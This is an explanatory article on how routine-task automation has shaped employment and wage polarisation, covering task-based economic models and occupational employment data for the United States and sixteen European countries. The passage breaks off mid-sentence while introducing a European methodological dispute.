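# Routine-task automation and wage polarisation across sectors

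## What routine tasks, middle-wage jobs and polarisation are

Employment polarisation is a fall in the employment share of middle-paid occupations while the shares of high-paid and low-paid ones rise. It began in many rich countries around 1980. Office clerks, bookkeepers, assemblers and machine operators shrank as a share of the workforce. The share of managers, professionals and technicians grew, and so, in most of these countries, did that of cleaners, carers and kitchen staff. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) counts four broad groups of middle-paid US occupations: sales; office support; production and repair; and machine operation and labouring. Together they made up 60 percent of US jobs outside farming in 1979 and 46 percent in 2012.

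The leading explanation for job polarisation is routine-biased technological change, the hypothesis that technology lowers demand for labour in tasks that follow explicit rules and raises it in others. Routine tasks were concentrated in factories and offices, so the hypothesis predicts that computers and robots cut jobs far more in car plants and insurance offices than in restaurants and nursing homes. Job polarisation can occur without wage polarisation, which is a fall in middle wages relative to both high and low wages, and the reverse is also possible.

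### Tasks, jobs and the four cells

A task is a unit of work activity, such as adding up an invoice or lifting a patient out of bed. A job is a set of tasks. Machines take over tasks, and whether the job disappears too depends on which tasks remain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), the official ten-year outlook for American jobs, allow for the possibility that a new technology changes the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing overall demand for the occupation.

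In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked which tasks a computer can perform. They argued that computers carry out stored instructions quickly and accurately, much as the Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Examples include watching the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. A task is non-routine if people cannot state its rules fully enough to program them.

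Whether a task is routine in this sense has little to do with how boring it is. Working out latitude and longitude with standard navigation aids takes training, yet Autor and colleagues listed it as an example of routine cognitive work. A hotel cleaner does much the same thing in every room, but the work is non-routine because it requires judgement. Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, points out that the cleaner has to judge that a soda can on the floor is probably rubbish and that a perfume bottle in the same spot probably fell there.

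Combining this distinction with the more familiar one between manual and cognitive work gives four categories. The examples and the expected effects of computers come from the 2003 paper.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping; calculation; repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's. *Substantial substitution* | Forming and testing hypotheses; medical diagnosis; legal writing; persuading and selling; managing others. *Strong complementarity* |
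| **Manual** | Picking or sorting; repetitive assembly. *Substantial substitution* | Janitorial work; truck driving. *Little of either* |

Substitution means the machine does the task in the worker's place. Complementarity means the machine makes the worker's effort more valuable, as when a lawyer can search all the relevant literature before writing. Economists often call non-routine cognitive tasks "abstract".

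Autor, Levy and Murnane mainly wanted to explain why employers wanted more graduates, and their formal model left out janitors and truck drivers. In *Lousy and lovely jobs*, a study of Britain, Goos and Manning (2003) worked out what the table implied for the lowest-paid jobs. If computers barely affect cleaning, low-paid work need not shrink.

### Why people could not write down the rules

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the reason in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." His example was driving, a skill that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. Autor adds cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, naming a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. People learn these skills by practice, and most could not list the steps afterwards.

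In conventional software, a programmer has to set out the steps, branches and exceptions in advance, so a computer could perform only tasks that somebody already understood explicitly. It could run a payroll but not organise a closet. Autor calls this limit Polanyi's paradox. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since the days of manual calculation, with most of the fall after 1980. That made codified work almost free, but it did not make the rules for cleaning a hotel room any clearer.

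Engineers could sometimes get round the problem by changing the surroundings. A machine that cannot handle clutter may work well on a factory floor where every part arrives in a known position. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had observed by 1960 that control over the environment can substitute for flexibility. A machine also does not have to copy everything a person does. Autor and colleagues noted that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, though they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

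Whether a task counts as routine depends partly on the setting and partly on the judgement of whoever classifies it. Picking is a routine manual task in the 2003 table, but by 2022 Autor was listing "picking and boxing items" with waiting tables and cleaning rooms as work that calls for dexterity and common sense.

### Which jobs are in the middle

Current American pay shows the three levels. In May 2025, fast food and counter workers earned an average of $32,150 a year, customer service representatives $46,590 and registered nurses $101,420, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The table below gives median pay for broader groups, from the Bureau's *Top skills by major occupational group*, alongside the kind of task that the task view associates with each level.

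| Pay level | Typical tasks | Occupational groups and median annual pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Non-routine manual | Food preparation and serving, $35,050; personal care, $36,410; cleaning and grounds maintenance, $37,680; healthcare support, $38,340 |
| **Middle** | Routine manual and routine cognitive | Production, $46,990; office and administrative support, $47,450 |
| **High** | Abstract | Business and finance, $82,660; healthcare practitioners and technicians, $86,530; computing and mathematics, $109,280; management, $126,520 |

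Autor's middle-wage group matches current wages only roughly. Sales, which he placed in the middle, now has a median wage of $38,530, less than $200 above healthcare support. Repair workers, whom he grouped with production workers, earn $59,620. Office and production staff earn slightly less than the median for all occupations, $50,980. They are "middle-wage" in the sense that they rank above most service work and well below the professions.

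Routine work ended up in the middle of the wage range because pay depends on what a worker can do and how many others can do it. Many adults can learn to clean rooms or serve food with modest training, which keeps wages low even when demand for the work grows. Medicine and law require years of study, which limits the supply of new workers and keeps pay high. Clerical and machine work fell in between. It required schooling, accuracy or manual skill, and before computers, employers could get these only by hiring people.

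Clerks once ranked higher on the pay scale. Nineteenth-century technology greatly increased the need for people to process information, and the number of clerks rose. At the start of the twentieth century, Autor writes, Americans who had finished high school were an educated elite and earned a substantial premium as bookkeepers and clerks. Their skill was following exact procedures reliably, which also made their work programmable once computers became cheap. Routine tasks were linked to middling pay in the late twentieth century, but not by definition, and a technology with different abilities could affect jobs elsewhere on the pay scale.

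### The older view: technology favours the educated

Before the task view, economists had a simpler account called skill-biased technological change, in which new technology raises the productivity of educated workers more than that of everyone else, so employers want more of them. Manning (2004), in *We Can Work It Out*, described it as the consensus view. It fitted the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's 1974 image of a race between technology, which raises the demand for educated workers, and schooling, which raises their supply. This race helps explain why American graduates' pay advantage shrank in the 1970s, when college attainment was rising quickly, and surged in the 1980s, when attainment among young adults levelled off.

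Firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. Autor and colleagues objected that calling the technology "skill-biased" only labels this correlation, without explaining what computers do that makes graduates more useful.

The standard version also struggles to explain falling wages. In it, technology only makes workers more productive, though some gain more than others. *Tasks at Work* (2026), a recent review of the task approach, notes that skill-biased change in this model always raises the real wages of low-skill workers, even as it widens inequality. But between 1979 and 2017, by Autor's figures, the real weekly earnings of American men in full-time work fell by 21 percent for those with only a high school diploma and by 25 percent for those without one. Workers without a degree were also becoming scarcer over those years, which should have raised their wages.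 However, women's earnings rose at every level of education, and weaker unions, lower real minimum wages and foreign competition may explain part of the men's losses. The figures are therefore strong evidence against the simple model, but weaker evidence that computers caused the losses.

Low-paid employment distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. If technology simply favours educated workers, low-paid and middle-wage jobs should both decline while the best-paid jobs grow, a pattern economists call occupational upgrading. If technology replaces routine tasks, middle-wage jobs should decline while low-paid jobs such as cleaning remain. Goos and Manning found that British employment was polarising into "lovely" and "lousy" jobs, and therefore judged the routine-task explanation more accurate.

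### Jobs can polarise when wages do not

In a hypothetical economy of ten workers, three earn 10 an hour, four earn 20 and three earn 40. Machines take over some of the middle group's tasks, and two of its members have to move to other jobs, one paying 10 and the other 40. Four workers now earn 10, two earn 20 and four earn 40.

The middle group has halved, from 40 percent of employment to 20 percent. Yet each job pays what it did before, and the median wage, halfway between the fifth- and sixth-highest wages, is still 20. Because they changed jobs, one of the two movers now earns half as much and the other twice as much.

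Economists usually measure the spread of wages with two ratios. The 90/50 ratio is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the median, and the 50/10 ratio is the median divided by the wage at the 10th percentile. In the ten-worker economy, both ratios equal 2 before and after the machines arrive. Wages polarise when the 90/50 ratio rises and the 50/10 ratio falls, which can happen without any change in employment. If the four middle workers had kept their jobs but taken a wage cut from 20 to 16, the 90/50 ratio would have risen to 2.5 and the 50/10 ratio would have fallen to 1.6.

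The lowest wages can also fall relative to middle wages while employment polarises. People who lose clerical or factory jobs can often move into cleaning or catering, which may push down pay in those jobs. If the newcomer's arrival in the first story cuts the lowest wage from 10 to 8, employment polarises just as before, but the 50/10 ratio rises to 2.5 because the worst-paid have fallen further behind the middle. Autor therefore holds that the task view makes a firm prediction about the shape of employment growth but an ambiguous one about wages.

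### Machine learning and exposure

Machine learning is software that infers how to do a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Given enough labelled photographs, it can learn to recognise chairs although nobody has managed to define one. Tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully explain, therefore no longer prevents a task from being automated. The abstract work that computers used to complement, such as diagnosis and legal writing, can also be automated.

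Researchers can no longer sort tasks by whether someone could write down the rules for them, so they score occupations for exposure, which is how far a technology could perform an occupation's tasks or how far people already use it for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, new in August 2026, combine both measures into four levels. The trade publication TechInformed reported that the highest level has 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives.

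Exposure to a technology does not show whether workers gain or lose from it. Spreadsheets affected both financial analysts and bookkeepers. Autor observes that they let analysts do faster and deeper calculations but may have replaced bookkeepers who did routine work.

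## Economic models of why machines replace the middle

Autor and colleagues set out the first formal model of routine-task automation in 2003. In it, the falling price of computing both reduces demand for bookkeepers and raises demand for analysts. Later economists' models include service workers such as cleaners and waiters, and firms that compare the price of a machine with the wage of the worker it would replace.

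### Clerks who compete with computers

The economy in the 2003 model makes one product from two kinds of task:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is human labour in routine tasks, C is computer capital and L_N is human labour in non-routine tasks. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine tasks in production. Adding L_R and C makes workers and computers perfect substitutes in routine tasks, so a firm can get another unit of routine work from either. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracket, so the more routine work the economy does, the more an extra hour of non-routine work is worth.

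Firms can buy any amount of computing at a price ρ per unit of routine work. None of them will pay a clerk more than ρ for the same unit, so the routine wage is w_R = ρ. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper, so does clerical work. (Before computers were cheap enough to compete with clerks, their price had no such hold on wages.)

The non-routine wage depends on how much routine work supports each unit of non-routine work. Call this ratio θ, equal to (L_R + C) / L_N. In a competitive market each input earns what its last unit adds to output, which gives

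w_R = (1 − β) · θ^(−β)  and  w_N = β · θ^(1−β)

If β and the computer price are both 0.5, the first equation becomes 0.5 / √θ = 0.5, so θ is 1, and the second gives a non-routine wage of 0.5 × √1 = 0.5. If the computer price then falls to 0.25, firms buy computing until the last unit of routine work adds only 0.25 to output, which happens when θ reaches 4. The non-routine wage doubles to 0.5 × √4 = 1, while the routine wage halves.

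These are wages per unit of work, and people differ in how many units they can produce. Each worker picks whichever kind of task pays them more. The table shows four hypothetical workers who are equally good at routine tasks.

| Units per hour: routine / non-routine | Hourly pay when ρ = 0.5 | Hourly pay when ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 1 | 2.50, routine work | 1.25, routine work |
| 5 / 2 | 2.50, routine work | 2.00, non-routine work |
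| 5 / 4 | 2.50, routine work | 4.00, non-routine work |
| 5 / 6 | 3.00, non-routine work | 6.00, non-routine work |

Two of the three clerks change jobs, and one of those two ends up worse off. The clerk who stays loses half their pay. People are leaving routine work while firms want more of it, so computers supply the whole increase in routine work.

The model implies that the industries needing the most routine work will buy the most computers as the price falls. Autor and colleagues tested this on 140 American industries. An industry whose routine share of tasks was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked, on average, about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997. The link was statistically significant, but the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries.

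The model does not explain growth in low-paid jobs. L_N stands for analysis, persuasion and management, so clerks who leave routine work can only move into professional work. Employment therefore shifts upwards, with fewer clerks and more analysts. To produce polarisation, the model would also have to let displaced clerks move into low-paid work.

### Adding manual work

Autor, Katz and Kearney (2005), in *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, added a third kind of task, the non-routine manual work of cleaners, guards and drivers. In their model, output depends on abstract, routine and manual tasks multiplied together. Graduates do only abstract work, which high-school workers cannot do. High-school workers are all equally good at manual work, but some are much better than others at routine work.

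When computers get cheaper, the routine wage falls with their price, as before. The weaker clerks can then earn more as cleaners, so they move into manual work. Graduates gain because more routine and manual work supports theirs. Manual workers gain from the extra routine work but lose from the arrival of former clerks. If the three kinds of task have equal weight, halving the computer price raises the manual wage by about 41 percent when nobody moves. If enough clerks move to double the amount of manual labour, that gain disappears and the graduates' wage doubles. The task view therefore makes no firm prediction about pay at the bottom, because the result depends on how many clerks move.

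The model also shows how the average pay of clerks can rise while the market value of clerical work falls. Suppose one clerk produces 0.9 units an hour and another 0.6, at a rate of 20 per unit, so they earn 18 and 12 an hour and average 15. Cleaning pays 11. If the rate drops to 18, the slower clerk would earn only 10.80 and so leaves to work as a cleaner. The faster clerk stays and earns 16.20, which is now the average for clerks. Anyone who tests the model with average pay by occupation has to account for which workers left.

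### What consumers do with the savings

In a 2013 model, the economists David Autor and David Dorn moved manual work into its own industry. One industry makes goods with abstract labour, routine labour and computers. The other provides personal services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, with manual labour alone. Computers in this model can make goods cheaper, but they cannot make service workers such as barbers more productive.

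Whether service jobs grow then depends on how customers spend the money they save. If they treat goods and services as poor substitutes, they still want haircuts as much as before when televisions get cheaper, and they have more money to spend on them. Services take a growing share of spending and draw in the workers whom computers displace. If goods and services are close substitutes, people buy many more of the cheaper goods and fewer haircuts, and the goods industry keeps more of its workers.

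Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is roughly the percentage by which people increase their purchases of goods relative to services when the relative price of goods falls by 1 percent. As the price of computers approaches zero, Autor and Dorn's model sends all the less-educated workers into services if

1/σ > 1 − m/b

where b is the weight of routine tasks in making goods and m measures how easily computers replace routine workers, from 0 (moderately) to 1 (perfectly). With perfect replacement the right-hand side is never above zero and the condition always holds. With b = 0.8 and m = 0.4 the right-hand side is 0.5, so service employment takes over if σ is below 2.

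Service wages keep pace with graduates' wages in the long run only under a stricter condition, that σ is 1 or less. In the numerical example, if σ were 1.5, service jobs would multiply while service workers' pay fell ever further behind that of professionals. Autor and Dorn tested the model by comparing local labour markets in the United States.

Consumer demand also affects employment in the jobs that machines affect directly. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, illustrate this with a hamburger, which needs one bun and one patty. To put numbers on their example, suppose 100 bun-makers and 100 patty-makers produce 100 hamburgers an hour, and a new technique halves the labour needed for a patty. If people still want 100 hamburgers, 50 patty-makers lose their jobs but no bun-makers do.

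But hamburgers now take a quarter less labour, so they should be cheaper. If sales rise to 140, the kitchen needs 70 patty-makers and 140 bun-makers, ten more people in total than at the start. Bun-making gains 40 jobs even though the invention only changed patty-making. If sales rise only to 120, total employment falls to 180. Total employment breaks even at about 133 hamburgers, where customers spend as much in total as they did before (counting labour as the only cost). Patty-makers lose jobs even when sales reach 140, because sales would have to double to keep them all employed.

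Goos and colleagues built this channel into a model of 16 European countries from 1993 to 2006. Each occupation performs one task with the help of another input, such as a machine or a worker abroad. When machines get cheaper, an occupation loses jobs if firms can replace workers with machines within its task more easily than they can replace that task with another. Routine-task automation explained more of the polarisation than offshoring did. Shifts in demand between products reduced the polarisation, because industries that rely heavily on routine work can cut their prices most, and the extra sales save some of the jobs.

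### Why low wages protect simple tasks

The models so far are built on the assumption that machines do routine work. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) instead let firms choose which tasks to automate, and argue that machines took over middle-wage work partly because automating it saved the most money.

Suppose a clerk earns 20 an hour and processes 10 invoices an hour, while a cleaner earns 10 an hour and cleans 10 rooms an hour. A machine that costs 18 an hour could process 12 invoices or clean 12 rooms in that time, at 1.50 each. The firm replaces the clerk with the machine because an invoice costs 2.00 with a clerk. It keeps the cleaner, although the machine is faster, because a room costs only 1.00 with a cleaner. If a cleaner can process only four invoices an hour, the firm can't save money by moving cleaners to the clerk's job, since each invoice would cost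 2.50.

Acemoglu and Loebbing's full model has a continuous range of tasks, from the simplest to the most complex, and a continuous range of workers. More skilled workers have their greatest advantage in more complex tasks. Each task goes to whoever, or whatever, does it most cheaply. The simplest task stays with the least skilled worker if

(wage ÷ worker's productivity) < (cost of capital ÷ machine's productivity)

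Automation is "interior" when machines do a middle range of tasks and people keep both the simplest and the most complex. The simplest tasks may stay with people because machines are bad at simple manual work, which is Autor's explanation from Polanyi's paradox, or because the workers who do them have low wages.

Cheap labour at the bottom does not by itself make automation begin in the middle. The machine's advantage over the least skilled workers must also grow as tasks become a little more complex. It does in the example, where the machine is 1.2 times as productive as the cleaner with rooms and three times as productive with invoices. At the top, the most skilled workers must become more productive relative to the machine as complexity rises. If either condition fails, automation starts at one end of the range. So the wage explanation still depends partly on the technological one.

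Further falls in the price of machines can carry automation out of the middle. If the machine in the example came to cost 9 an hour, it would clean rooms for 0.75 each and replace the cleaner too, unless the cleaner's wage also fell. Where automation ends up depends on how machines compare with people at the two extremes:

- If machines do relatively better in the simplest tasks than in the most complex ones, against both the least and the most skilled workers, automation eventually takes all the simple tasks.
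- If that is true only against the most skilled workers, automation stays interior.
- If it is true against neither group, automation eventually takes the most complex tasks.

A minimum wage can bring the first outcome forward. If the cleaner's pay rises to 16, a room costs 1.60 to clean, slightly more than with the machine. In the model, this holds only if somewhat better-skilled workers, whom firms still employ at the minimum, cannot do the simplest tasks more cheaply than machines. In a simulation of the United States, Acemoglu and Loebbing raise the minimum from $10.35 to $16.10 an hour. Wages rise by up to 10 percent at the bottom and fall by up to 5 percent at the top, and total employment drops by about 10 percent, with all the losses at the bottom. This very large employment effect comes from a model with perfectly competitive labour markets, where employers have no market power for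 a minimum wage to offset.

A shortage of low-skilled workers has a similar effect, because it raises their pay. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite the end of the Bracero programme, which shut about half a million Mexican farmworkers out of American agriculture and led farms to replace their labour with machinery.

### What decides whether wages fall

Automation affects pay through two opposing forces. In *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) define the displacement effect as the harm to workers whose tasks machines take over, and the productivity effect as the tendency of cheaper production to raise everyone's wages. Displaced workers also compete for other workers' tasks, which spreads the harm to those workers through what Acemoglu and Restrepo call ripple effects.

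The productivity effect raises wages about equally in all occupations, while displacement affects some much more than others. An occupation's relative wage therefore depends on displacement, and the productivity effect determines whether a fall in its relative wage is also a fall in its real wage. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) separates the same two effects to analyse both earlier automation and AI.

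In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, a worker in direct competition with a machine that becomes 10 percent cheaper must take a wage cut of about the same size or find another task. Productivity rises by roughly the machine's share of national income multiplied by the fall in its cost. Equipment and software earned about 16 percent of American income in 1980, so a 10 percent fall in their cost would raise productivity by about 1.6 percent, compared with only 0.2 percent if their share had been 2 percent.

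In the model, the worst wage losses come early in automation. When machines do few tasks, making them cheaper adds little output, and wages fall in absolute terms for the workers whose skills are most similar to the machines'. Once machines do many tasks, the same price cut raises output far more, partly because it improves work that machines took over long ago, where it displaces no one. Workers whose strengths match a machine's almost exactly lose in either case.

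Average wages always rise in the model because it makes the favourable assumptions that firms can get any amount of capital at a constant cost and that markets are competitive. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model, by contrast, the stock of machines is fixed in the short run. Automation then raises their price, which reduces the productivity gain, and the wages of both high- and low-skilled workers can fall. Over time firms build more machines and total wages recover, though the group whose tasks were automated may still be worse off.

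Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted their model to American wages in 1980 and to estimates of how automation changed them by 2016. Over that period the real cost of equipment and software fell by 79 percent. The model reproduces the small change in the bottom half of the wage distribution and the much larger widening at the top. This good fit is unsurprising, since the model has six parameters to match seven figures. The fitted values also satisfy the conditions for interior automation, which is more telling because Acemoglu and Loebbing did not impose them. The model fits the level of wages less well. In the model, cheaper machines raise the median wage by roughly 35 percent, whereas the estimates put automation's effect on it near zero. Acemoglu and Loebbing attribute the gap to improvements in tasks that machines already did, which the estimates exclude.

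### Where the predictions differ

The models differ most on pay at the bottom. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, interior automation polarises wages whenever it polarises employment, because the least skilled workers are further than middle-skilled workers from the automated tasks and so gain on them in pay. In the 2005 model and Autor and Dorn's, the lowest wages can rise or fall relative to the middle. If employment polarised in a country while its lowest-paid workers fell further behind the middle, Acemoglu and Loebbing would need another force, such as a falling minimum wage, to explain it.

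The models also differ on what happens as machines keep getting cheaper. In the 2005 model, once no workers remain in routine work, further price falls benefit graduates and manual workers in equal proportion. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, machines can eventually take over the simplest tasks, after which each further price fall widens inequality across the whole wage distribution. A simulation of AI in their paper moves towards this outcome.

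If low wages are what keeps machines out of low-paid work, a higher minimum wage should increase automation, but it should have little effect if machines cannot do the work. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders between 1992 and 2021. A 10 percent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to its average. Firms therefore respond to the price of low-paid labour, but factories already used robots, so the result does not show whether a higher minimum wage would lead firms to automate cleaning or care.

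In *Rise of the Machines*, Feng and Graetz (2015) propose that when two tasks are equally hard for an engineer to automate, firms automate the one that takes people longer to learn, because trained labour costs more. Their example is fast food, which takes a few simple steps to prepare in a controlled kitchen. Suitable machines existed, yet people kept doing this work while factories automated harder assembly work. A strict division between routine and non-routine tasks does not easily explain this case, because the kitchen work looks routine.

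Feng and Graetz's model implies that employment should fall in jobs that require a moderate amount of training, and that those jobs should require less training as machines take over the parts that were hard to learn. They found both patterns in American data for 1971 to 2008. In online retailers' warehouses, for example, organising the stock so that someone could find it again once took skill. Software now does that and directs workers through a hand-held device, leaving them to walk, carry and pack. *Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation* (2020), a later version of the paper, also reports supporting evidence from the United States.

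High pay need not reflect training or skill. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo study jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union or a generous employer. Suppose such a worker earns 25 an hour, could earn 18 in another job, and could be replaced by a machine that costs 22 an hour. The firm saves 3 an hour by automating, but the economy loses 4, because it spends 22 on a machine to free labour worth 18.

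If firms pick their targets this way, pay should become more equal among similar workers, because the best-paid lose their premium. Productivity should also grow less than the spread of new technology would suggest. According to MIT's account of the published paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this targeting offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains between 1980 and 2016.

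## Employment counts by occupation in the United States and Europe

Most of the evidence that employment polarised comes from charts that rank occupations by their pay in a starting year and show how each one's share of employment changed afterwards. Polarisation produces a U shape, while occupational upgrading produces a steady rise from the lowest-paid occupations to the highest-paid.

The ranking is fixed, so cleaners stay at the low end even if they later win a large pay rise. The chart therefore shows which jobs grew but not how their wages changed.

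### How researchers draw the chart

Occupations differ greatly in size, so American researchers usually cut the ranking into 100 slices that each hold 1 percent of workers in the starting year. Suppose the worst-paid occupation employs 0.6 percent of workers and the next one 1.4 percent. The bottom slice takes all of the first occupation and 0.4 points of the second, whose remaining 1.0 points fill the next slice. If the second occupation later grows to 2.1 percent of employment, 0.2 points of its gain go to the bottom slice and 0.5 to the one above. Large occupations such as secretaries can stretch across as many as four slices, as Hunt and Nunn (2019) point out in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*

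Researchers then fit a smooth curve to the 100 points. In the paper that added manual work to the task model, Autor and colleagues drew an influential American version in which each point on the curve depends on the nearest 80 slices. This smoothing shows the overall shape but hides narrow dips, and a few large occupations can change a long stretch of the curve.

European surveys often distinguish only about 20 broad occupations. Researchers who use these surveys tend to sort the occupations into low-, middle- and high-paid groups and compare the employment totals.

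### The American and British counts

Autor and colleagues used American census records for 1980, 1990 and 2000 to measure each occupation's share of all hours worked. They ranked occupations by their workers' average schooling in 1980, then by median hourly pay. Both rankings showed the same pattern. In the 1980s, the occupations with the least schooling lost share, and growth rose almost linearly with schooling. A U-shaped pattern appeared in the 1990s, when high-skill jobs grew fastest, low-skill jobs grew modestly and middle-skill jobs did worst.

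Sorting employment by task content shows that, in the 1990s, work heavy in routine tasks declined at an increasing rate, while work heavy in non-routine manual tasks stopped declining. This fits the routine-task hypothesis more closely than a U-shape alone, because it ties the losses to a kind of task as well as to a level of pay.

Britain polarised earlier: the growth at both ends that Goos and Manning found there dates back to 1975.

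### Sixteen European countries

Britain and the United States had both seen large rises in wage inequality, so polarisation might have been peculiar to countries like them. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2009), in *Job Polarization in Europe*, checked this with labour force surveys from 15 countries and social security records from Germany. They ranked 21 occupations by average European pay in 1993. The four lowest-paid accounted for 22 percent of hours worked in the average country, the middle nine for 46 percent and the eight highest-paid for 32 percent. The table shows the change in each group's share by 2006. The three patterns are based on the signs of the changes.

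| | Lowest-paid | Middling | Highest-paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both ends grew** | | | |
| Belgium | +1.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 |
| Germany | +3.1 | −8.7 | +5.7 |
| Greece | +1.8 | −6.1 | +4.3 |
| Netherlands | +2.3 | −4.7 | +2.4 |
| Norway | +5.0 | −6.5 | +1.6 |
| Spain | +1.0 | −7.0 | +6.1 |
| Sweden | +1.9 | −6.9 | +5.0 |
| United Kingdom | +5.8 | −10.3 | +4.6 |
| **Only the highest-paid grew** | | | |
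| Austria | −0.6 | −14.6 | +15.2 |
| Denmark | −1.0 | −7.2 | +8.1 |
| France | −0.7 | −12.1 | +12.8 |
| Italy | −8.2 | −9.1 | +17.3 |
| Luxembourg | −1.7 | −8.5 | +10.1 |
| **Only the lowest-paid grew** | | | |
| Finland | +6.7 | −6.5 | −0.1 |
| Ireland | +6.2 | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| Portugal | +2.4 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| **Average of 16 countries** | **+1.6** | **−7.8** | **+6.2** |

*Change in share of hours worked, 1993 to 2006, in percentage points.*

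Middle-paid occupations lost employment share in all 16 countries. But if polarisation requires both low-paid and high-paid occupations to grow, only eight countries polarised, and five upgraded. Goos and colleagues call polarisation pervasive because they require only that each end gain relative to the middle. Italy fails even this weaker test because its lowest-paid jobs shrank proportionally faster than its middle-paid ones, and Portugal fails it because its highest-paid jobs did not gain relative to the middle.

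Across all 16 countries combined, the share of total employment held by metal and machinery workers fell by 2.3 percentage points, and the shares held by machine operators and office clerks fell by about 2 points each. Among low-paid occupations, personal and protective service workers gained 1.2 points and cleaners and similar workers gained 1.0, but shop sales staff lost 1.4.

Goos and colleagues left out farming, fishing, public administration and education in their 2011 paper. In that paper, Italy was no longer an exception, and neither was Portugal if customer service clerks were counted as low-paid. They extended the data to 2010 in the version published in 2014 and again found polarisation across the 16 countries.

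### What average pay hides

An occupation's average wage can be a poor guide to what its workers earn. Hunt and Nunn found that in 1983 only three of 330 American occupations had an average wage at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages, so most of the country's lowest-paid workers were in occupations with higher average wages. Middle earners were also spread across the chart. People who earned between the 40th percentile and the median made up no more than 17 percent of any slice, including those in the middle. Between 1973 and 2018, 86 percent of the increase in American wage inequality, measured by the variance of log wages, arose within occupations, which the chart cannot show.

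Hunt and Nunn therefore grouped workers by each worker's own wage. They divided the 1979 workforce into quarters at $11.71, $17.05 and $25.25 an hour in 2018 dollars, and kept these boundaries fixed in real terms. By 2018 the top group had grown to 35 percent of workers, while the bottom group had fallen to 18 percent after reaching 30 percent in the mid-1980s. Women moved up steadily from the early 1980s, whereas men moved down during the 1980s and only partly recovered. The middle shrank, as in the occupational chart, but mostly because people moved up.

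A general rise in real wages also moves workers across fixed wage boundaries, even if the gaps between their wages stay the same. Hunt and Nunn therefore measured how far wages were from the median. Almost all the change between 1973 and 2018 was in the top half, where wages moved further above the median.

In the early 1970s, almost 70 percent of workers in the lowest-paid occupations belonged to the bottom wage group, but by 2018 only half did. A cleaner whose real wage rises from $11 to $13, for example, leaves the bottom group but is still a cleaner. Low-paid occupations could therefore have expanded while low-wage work shrank. This is a strong objection to using occupational charts as evidence about inequality, but a weaker one to the task hypothesis, which concerns the work people do. Hunt and Nunn accept that occupations can be a reliable guide to tasks at a given time.

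In their study of Britain, Goos and Manning gave each occupation its own spread of wages and held that spread fixed while employment shares changed. On that basis, job polarisation could account for half of the rise in the 90/50 wage gap and a third of the rise in the 50/10 gap.

### New codes for old jobs

The American count also depends on how officials define occupations. The US Census Bureau revises its list of occupations every ten years, and the 2000 revision was so large that researchers cannot match the old and new codes exactly. From 2000 to 2002, the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, classified workers under both systems. Hunt and Nunn used this overlap to show that the new codes alone made low-paid occupations look bigger.

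Hunt and Nunn then followed the lowest-paid occupations, which employed a tenth of workers in 1983, and corrected for the change in occupation codes. These occupations' share of employment showed no trend until about 2002, rose until about 2012, and then levelled off and fell. Using the old codes, they found only slight growth among the lowest-paid occupations in the 1990s. When they deliberately switched to the new codes for 2000, they found considerable growth, much like the curve Autor published in 2015. *Job Polarization in the U.S.* used two other methods to make the codes consistent and found that jobs did not polarise more in the 1990s than in the 1980s.

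Farm jobs pay little and declined for decades, so leaving them out, as most American studies do, makes growth in low-wage employment look stronger. Cerina, Moro and Rendall found in *A Note on Employment and Wage Polarization in the US* that excluding farm jobs increases measured polarisation and changes its timing, with some sign of a U-shaped pattern even before 1980.

Hunt and Nunn conclude that computers cannot explain both rising wage inequality and occupational polarisation, because computerisation and rising inequality began long before 2002. This follows if polarisation means growth at the bottom. Goos and colleagues use a weaker test, which is met if the share in the middle falls while the share at the bottom stays flat. Hunt and Nunn do not dispute that the middle fell.

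Autor has also pointed out that jobs do polarise among workers without a degree, a growing share of whom work in low-paid occupations. The count for the whole workforce could hide this, because fewer and fewer workers lack a degree. Hunt and Nunn accept that this is possible but consider it difficult to test.

### Whether Europe upgraded instead

In 2012 the researcher Enrique Fernández-Macías went back to the data that Goos and colleagues had used, for the same countries and years, and found no common European pattern. By his count, jobs polarised in continental countries, upgraded in the Nordic countries and Luxembourg, and did some of both in southern Europe. Torrejón Pérez, Hurley and colleagues (2023), in *Employment shifts in Europe from 1997 to 2021*, a paper he co-wrote, trace the disagreement to three choices:

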